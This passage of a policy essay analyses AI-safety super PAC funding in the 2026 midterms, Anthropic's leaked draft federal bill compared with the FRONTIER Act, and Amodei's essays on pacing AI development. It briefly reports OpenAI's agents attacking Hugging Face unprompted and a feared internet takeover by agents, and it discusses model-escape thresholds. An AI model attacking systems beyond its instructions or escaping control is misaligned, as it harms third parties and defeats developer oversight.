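On the other side, the largest network belongs to Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. It funds three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy (for Democratic candidates), and Defending Our Values (for Republican candidates). Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July.

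Anthropic may not have been the main donor to Public First Action, an AI safeguards group. The group announced at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) put Anthropic's contribution by then at $20 million. If the announcement was accurate, other donors had given about $60 million, and the public does not know most of their names.

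The super PACs do have to name their donors. The table combines the receipts to 30 September 2026 listed in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and *Public First*, leaving out transfers among the three.

| Who gave to the three super PACs | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | $24.3 million | 82% |
| Anthropic employees, including Dario Amodei | $3.4 million | 11% |
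| Employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI | $0.4 million | 1% |
| Other named donors | $0.6 million | 2% |
| Not on the lists of top donors | $1.0 million | 4% |

Citation Needed's *Public First* gives dates for most of the Anthropic employees' gifts. Amodei gave $1 million on 4 May, and five colleagues gave about $2.2 million between 8 and 22 June. Their largest gift, $999,900, came from Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff. On 12 June the Public First super PAC gave $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was backing a candidate in a New York primary that month.

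The $24.3 million from Public First Action is much harder to trace. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections, and Stan had written in July that the company restricted its contribution to policy education. If Public First Action kept to those terms, none of Anthropic's corporate money reached the super PACs. The other donors had given more than enough to cover the transfers. But if the group would have paid for policy education anyway, Anthropic's $40 million allowed it to spend more of its other money on candidates.

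Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calls it ironic that a group demanding transparency from AI companies was hiding its own donors. The secrecy creates the problem Shogren described, since outsiders can't tell a company's money from that of sincere supporters. But Anthropic announced its own gifts, which a company hiding behind campaigners would be unlikely to do.

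Other safety donors have no obvious tie to a lab. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency fund manager interviewed in *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), started giving because he feared that Leading the Future would frighten politicians into silence. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million by October. Some of these donors share friends and causes with people at Anthropic. Eliosoff is active in the effective altruism movement, but that doesn't give him a share in Anthropic's profits.

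### How much each side spent

Super PACs report independent expenditures, which are money spent for or against a candidate without coordination with a campaign. Leading the Future's network had reported $37.3 million across 50 races by late November, and Public First's network had reported $26.4 million by 1 December.

The safety side may have spent more on a broader count. Curi reported in mid-October that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million, including donations by individual AI researchers. Hashim and Irwin also mention that a new group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million of spending, and that Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047.

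Committees had to report their later donations by 3 December. Those reports matter most for Building the Future, which had declared no donations by 30 September but had spent $2.5 million by 1 December, according to Transformer's *Building the Future*.

Published totals run much higher, mainly because they count different things:

- White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, adds AI spending to the cryptocurrency industry's.
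- Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a figure of more than $180 million. It covers what AI companies, executives and investors on both sides gave to super PACs and nonprofits, whether or not those groups had spent it.
- Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* reaches $207 million by including $42 million for Donald Trump and $23.8 million for a cryptocurrency super PAC. It also describes Jobs and Democracy as supporting "pro-artificial intelligence industry candidates", while Transformer labels the same committee "pro-safety".

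Leading the Future also announced larger sums than it reported in its filings. It told NOTUS (2026) that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the large gifts listed for those months total $50 million. Some of the difference may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors, and some may have been pledges, such as the one for $25 million that Brockman later withdrew.

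Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, also reports a figure of $125 million, but as the amount that federal filings show came from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Citation Needed's list of contributions from the same donors totals $75 million. The $50 million difference equals the amount Andreessen and Horowitz gave, so Koltai's figure may count their money twice, once under their own names and once under the firm's.

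The totals for federal races leave out some spending on state politics. WYSU (2026) reported that Leading the Future had also funded a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, where politicians were fighting over state AI rules.

### What the money achieved

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big*, and Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million for him. The latter sum was 57 percent of what Public First's network spent directly on the midterms.

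Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had shown that it would spend heavily against a legislator who wrote an AI safety law, but it gained little in policy, since Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. We also can't say that its money decided the race, because the safety side spent nearly twice as much and still lost. Without either network's involvement, Bores might have won or might have lost by more.

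Results in the earlier primaries had been mixed. Transformer reported that Melissa Bean, whom Think Big supported, won in Illinois, and that Valerie Foushee, whom Jobs and Democracy supported, won in North Carolina. Jesse Jackson Jr. lost in Illinois despite $1.4 million from Think Big.

Leading the Future's biggest bet in the general election was on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost despite $5.2 million in support from its committees. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

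That claim overstates the effect of AI policy, because Republicans of all kinds did badly. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of their success to anger about data centres, which is a different issue from catastrophic risk. As a baseline, PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* shows that only 44 percent of all outside money in general-election races with a declared winner went to the winning side. SLF PAC, a large Republican group unconnected to AI, spent 3 percent of its $345 million on winners, while its Democratic counterpart, WinSenate, spent all of its money on winners. Republicans who lost with Leading the Future's support may have lost because of their party rather than AI policy.

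The victories are just as hard to interpret. White found that most of the races where AI and cryptocurrency groups spent money were for safe seats that their candidates would have won anyway. In the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election, the side they backed lost nine. Sledge calculated a few days before the vote that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, so the results provide very little evidence of what their money could have done there.

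The advertisements are another reason for doubt. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many didn't mention AI. Groups funded by Leading the Future praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior", and Public First's committees tailored their messages in the same way. These committees mostly appealed to party loyalty rather than making a Baptist's moral argument, and any donor could have paid for such appeals without them.

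The spending may have been aimed more at politicians than at voters. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and that decision would not show up in election results. Eliosoff and other donors gave to safety candidates because they feared this effect. By October, however, Leading the Future had spent less than its opponents expected. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

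### Is Anthropic paying its Baptists?

Anthropic's gifts fit the cooperative pattern and also support P1, the prediction that some regulated firms back the rule. The $40 million is stronger evidence of support than a press release would be.

The size of the gift doesn't show whether Anthropic expected to profit from it. As an investment, the gift would break even if it raised the chance of a law worth $4 billion to the company by one percentage point. The reporting laws that states have passed are worth far less than that to a frontier lab, but a strict limit on open-weight models might be worth that much.

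The employees' gifts are harder to explain as bootlegging. Suppose an employee owns 0.1 percent of Anthropic and gives $1 million. The gift would have to add $1 billion to the company's value for the employee to break even, and every other shareholder would benefit without paying. Financial self-interest is an even weaker explanation for the gifts from employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, who gave to a network funded by a competitor of their employers. Most of these people probably gave because they are worried about AI, although a senior executive such as Amodei may find it hard to separate that worry from the company's interests.

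### The labs on opposite sides

The spending is evidence against the idea that the big labs form a single bloc. Anthropic funded safety campaigners, while OpenAI's president funded opponents of the candidates those campaigners supported. Andreessen had warned in 2023 of a cartel of big AI companies seeking regulation. Two years later, he and OpenAI's president were the main donors to the same campaign against strict rules.

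Brockman's gifts were personal, so they do not prove OpenAI's corporate position. But Hashim and Irwin write that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found Leading the Future. OpenAI's staff were also divided, as Brockman found when he tried to give again, so even a single lab does not always act as one bootlegger.

Yandle's model can still hold if AI companies divide over a particular law according to who gains from it, as coal producers did over the scrubber rule. A defender of the model would then have to show what Anthropic would gain from the law and what OpenAI would lose. That is difficult for reporting laws, which put nearly the same duties on both companies and which both have welcomed.

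Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that wants stricter rules on political money, treats the two sides as one small group of companies and investors buying influence. This suits its purpose, because a voter may object to a few rich donors dominating the debate even when those donors disagree with each other. It is less helpful for finding a bootlegger, because donors who spend against each other want different laws.

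### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

When Anthropic announced its first gift in February 2026, it argued that opponents of AI safeguards had vast resources and that few organised groups were working on the other side. It said it did not want to stand by, and that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. Leading the Future had received $75 million by then, so Anthropic was right about the imbalance in disclosed money.

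Critics reply that a company can accept scrutiny and still gain overall. Citation Needed reports their suggestion that Anthropic is "simply pushing policies that would benefit its business". One aim that Anthropic listed in February, controls on AI chip exports, supports this suggestion because the controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic has much less to gain from another of its aims, transparency rules for the most powerful models.

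The critics also have to explain why Anthropic's gift could not be spent on elections. A company trying to buy a favourable law would normally want to help elect the people who would vote for it. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid the bad publicity that Brockman received, or it may have known that other donors would pay for the campaigns. However, the restriction does not prevent lobbying, and a company that wanted a particular clause could get more from lobbying than from advertisements that never mention AI.

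## Anthropic's 2026 draft bill and its call to pace AI development

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic asked for federal regulation three times. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. In October the press obtained a bill that the company had been showing privately to members of Congress. In November Amodei published a second essay with an outline for legislation. The bill is the best test of Yandle's claim that bootleggers care about the details of a rule, because a company that drafts a bill has to choose the details.

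Politico published the draft on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it and quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the draft contained proposals the company had been making since June. Under the draft, frontier labs would have to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. Outside evaluators would periodically examine each lab and its models. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the department.

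The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No other federal department or official could suspend a model.

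### The draft and the FRONTIER Act, clause by clause

Congress already had a bill on the subject, the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July and had developed as part of their Great American AI Act. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) names two more sponsors from each party. The table compares the text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with descriptions of Anthropic's draft from Politico and from Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). The last row also draws on PRIA, a bill-summary service.

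| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies blocking a model | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Same figures |
| Sources of harm | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from control | Same, plus chemical, nuclear and other weapons and unsupervised crimes such as theft |
| Who can block a model | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department makes the case | The Commerce Secretary, by an order that takes effect on delivery |
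| Evaluators | Register and certify themselves | Need a licence and must show independence from the AI industry |
| Who hires them | The lab, which may pay if the fee doesn't depend on the result | The lab |
| Later changes to the standards | Only Congress can make them | Officials review the rules for safety frameworks every year |
| State laws | Overrides those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides new duties in the same three areas |

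The two bills have nearly the same harm threshold. TechCrunch asked how Anthropic's draft would stop a lab's payments from influencing its evaluators. The same question applies to the FRONTIER Act, because labs also hire their own evaluators under that bill. But the FRONTIER Act requires officials to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe and it had not warned of the problem.

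The FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on established companies. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed evaluator, who would report at least every six months. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending would need a simpler yearly audit. The bill also makes any loss of control over a model a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which California's law did not cover.

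The evaluators are the most likely bootleggers in the FRONTIER Act. Licensing would limit their competition, and the bill would protect licence holders from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The bill's sponsors seem to have seen the risk to competition, since they ask the Government Accountability Office to report every year on barriers to entry in the market for evaluators.

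Safety advocates had not been entirely happy with this bill either. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

### What the advocates objected to

Shakeel Hashim, who writes for the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that Anthropic's draft might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

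Suppose, with invented numbers, that suspending a model for a month would cost $1 billion and the model has a 2 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage in that month. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the suspension is worth its cost. Calvin's complaint is slightly overstated, because the department could not bring a case without evidence of the risk. But a judge might well decide that a 2 percent chance was not "imminent", and the draft would then direct attention to the $1 billion cost of suspending the model.

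Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, criticised the clause on evaluators, predicting that evaluators who needed no licence would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before 2008. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside auditing of AI companies, objected that the draft would override state laws without creating federal rules that could "evolve in time".

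Hashim also counts Alex Bores among the critics. The draft would have overridden the RAISE Act, which Bores had sponsored. A super PAC linked to the group that Anthropic funds had backed his campaign for Congress, but that support did not win his loyalty.

Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules for lab security, containment failures and AI systems that do AI research. Brian Merchant, a critic of the technology industry who does not belong to the safety movement, called the draft a "bad joke" in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (2026). Better clauses would probably not have satisfied him, since he objects to AI companies writing their own laws at all.

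### Anthropic's defence and its change of position

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints his statement and disputes most of it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said a few congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published proposals as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to become law.

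He defended the role of the courts, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and that officials could abuse it. He compared the procedure to existing emergency powers for dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that the workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters could not be undone.

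Anthropic had a recent reason to fear the abuse Cimino described. Export controls in June had kept its two best models off the market for 19 days. For a model that earns $50 million a day, that would mean $950 million in lost sales, far more than any audit would cost. Hashim thought the draft was clearly the work of a company protecting itself from an unpredictable government. Yet Cimino also said the draft would leave export controls in place. If he was right, the draft would not have prevented what officials did in June.

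Cimino noted that Anthropic had copied California's figures for the harm threshold, and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. He conceded the most on preemption. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the company admitted that the bill's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Cimino wanted the bill to say more clearly that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

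The leak allowed Anthropic's private proposals to be compared with its public ones. In June Anthropic had published a policy framework calling for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported. The private draft included a narrow version of that power. The framework had also said that state rules should stay in force unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal, according to Quartz (2026). If critics were right about how weak the draft's federal standard was, the draft was more favourable to the company on this point than its public position.

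Amodei took a stronger position in a second essay on 30 November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei added that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who had attacked the October draft, agreed with him on both points.

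This fits poorly with P5, since a company that wanted one national statute would not invite the states to add to it. But the essay outlines legislation and does not present a new bill, so the wording Anthropic next proposes to legislators will be better evidence.

### Did the draft favour Anthropic over its rivals?

The draft supports Yandle's general claim that companies care about details. Anthropic and its critics agreed that evaluators should inspect labs and that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model, but they disagreed about who would license the evaluators and what a judge would have to weigh. Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53 with Anthropic's support a year earlier, now disagreed with the company over specific clauses.

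The draft supports P2 only in part, because none of the disputed clauses burdens entrants. Through them Anthropic was seeking protection against government action, as companies of every size do. Lenient evaluators would cost a start-up little too, and the Commerce Department would find it as hard to block a competitor's model as to block Anthropic's. The FRONTIER Act's licensing of evaluators would come closer to an entry barrier, but Anthropic left it out of its draft.

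A month later, the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The draft provides some evidence for that accusation but almost no evidence for Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, at least if he meant rules that shut out start-ups.

The advocates also differed from those in Andreessen's essay, who are naive and find out too late what the law contains. Within four days of the leak, they had compared the draft with a rival bill, identified the clauses that helped Anthropic and obtained a promise of changes. But they could do this only because someone gave the text to Politico. Had it stayed confidential, a congressional office might have copied the clauses into a bill under its own name, and campaigners would have had to work out who wanted them.

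### Amodei's plan to slow the industry down

Amodei had published the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

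He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety research could keep up, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also thought the pause that campaigners had demanded in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

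The plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

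Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who all lead competitors of Anthropic, welcomed the essay within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Trent, a blogger, was hostile to it and wrote that the word "frontier" in Amodei's plan "functions like a moat".

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a shorter piece about the same essay, he added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay his company's share sale. He also thought the comparison with banking failed because bank supervisors can rely on the threat of serious government penalties.

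Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was not convinced that the proposed measures addressed the danger Amodei described. He also quoted Anthropic's earlier argument that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. If so, a company would have reason to seek an agreement that binds everyone, whether it was motivated by safety or wanted to keep its lead.

### Would a slowdown protect the leader?

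The model does not settle the question, because a limit on the whole industry reduces the leading company's sales but may also protect its lead. Weyerhaeuser profited from the spotted owl restrictions because they made lumber scarce. A slowdown in AI would not create scarcity, since labs could still meet all the demand for their existing models. The leader would instead gain because its rivals would take longer to match what it already sold.

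Suppose the leading lab earns an extra $1 billion a month because its model is the best on the market. In six months its rivals will match that model and the extra profit will disappear, but by then the lab will have a new model that earns extra profit. If every lab works at half speed, both changes take twelve months. From the seventh month to the twelfth, the leader keeps earning the extra $1 billion a month from the old model but gives up the extra profit from the new one, so it gains from the slowdown only if the new model would have earned less than $1 billion a month extra.

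Outsiders can't observe that second figure. Investors' hopes for future models suggest that it is large and that the leader would lose from a slowdown. But slower progress would benefit the labs as a group by letting them all spend less on training, which no lab can safely do alone. Yandle predicted in his 2024 article that rivals would agree to hold back new products. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage".

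The result also depends on who stays outside the agreement. If American labs work at half speed, a Chinese competitor that starts six months behind and works at full speed gains half a month on them every month and catches up in a year. A slowdown that bound only American labs would therefore be bad for Anthropic unless something else slowed the Chinese labs.

Who benefits from a limit also depends on how legislators write it. A limit on how fast each lab may improve from its current level would preserve the order of the labs and favour the leader. A ceiling on how capable any model may be would stop the leader first and let the others catch up. Both would slow the frontier, so which one Anthropic asks for could help show whether it is acting as a bootlegger.

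Three leaders of labs trailing Anthropic agreed with Amodei's plan. If it mainly protected Anthropic's lead, they should have objected. Their agreement is therefore evidence against Trent's reading, but it is fairly weak because it did not commit them to anything. Anthropic's one immediate commitment, to admit evaluators, was also much less demanding than a slowdown would be, and the company could still redact METR's October report.

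In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a wider effort to pace the frontier. He also said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thought this was true on some occasions and not on others.

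In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. That overlooks OpenAI, which Mowshowitz said also wanted to pace development. The proposals may get a better hearing in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. However, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thought the White House might still resist.

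The second essay also addressed the objection that China would overtake America if America slowed down. Amodei argued that the United States had enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to hold China back. He supported three measures on chip exports, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Nvidia was lobbying against. These measures fit P3 much better than the slowdown does, because they would restrict Anthropic's Chinese competitors without limiting its own chip supply.
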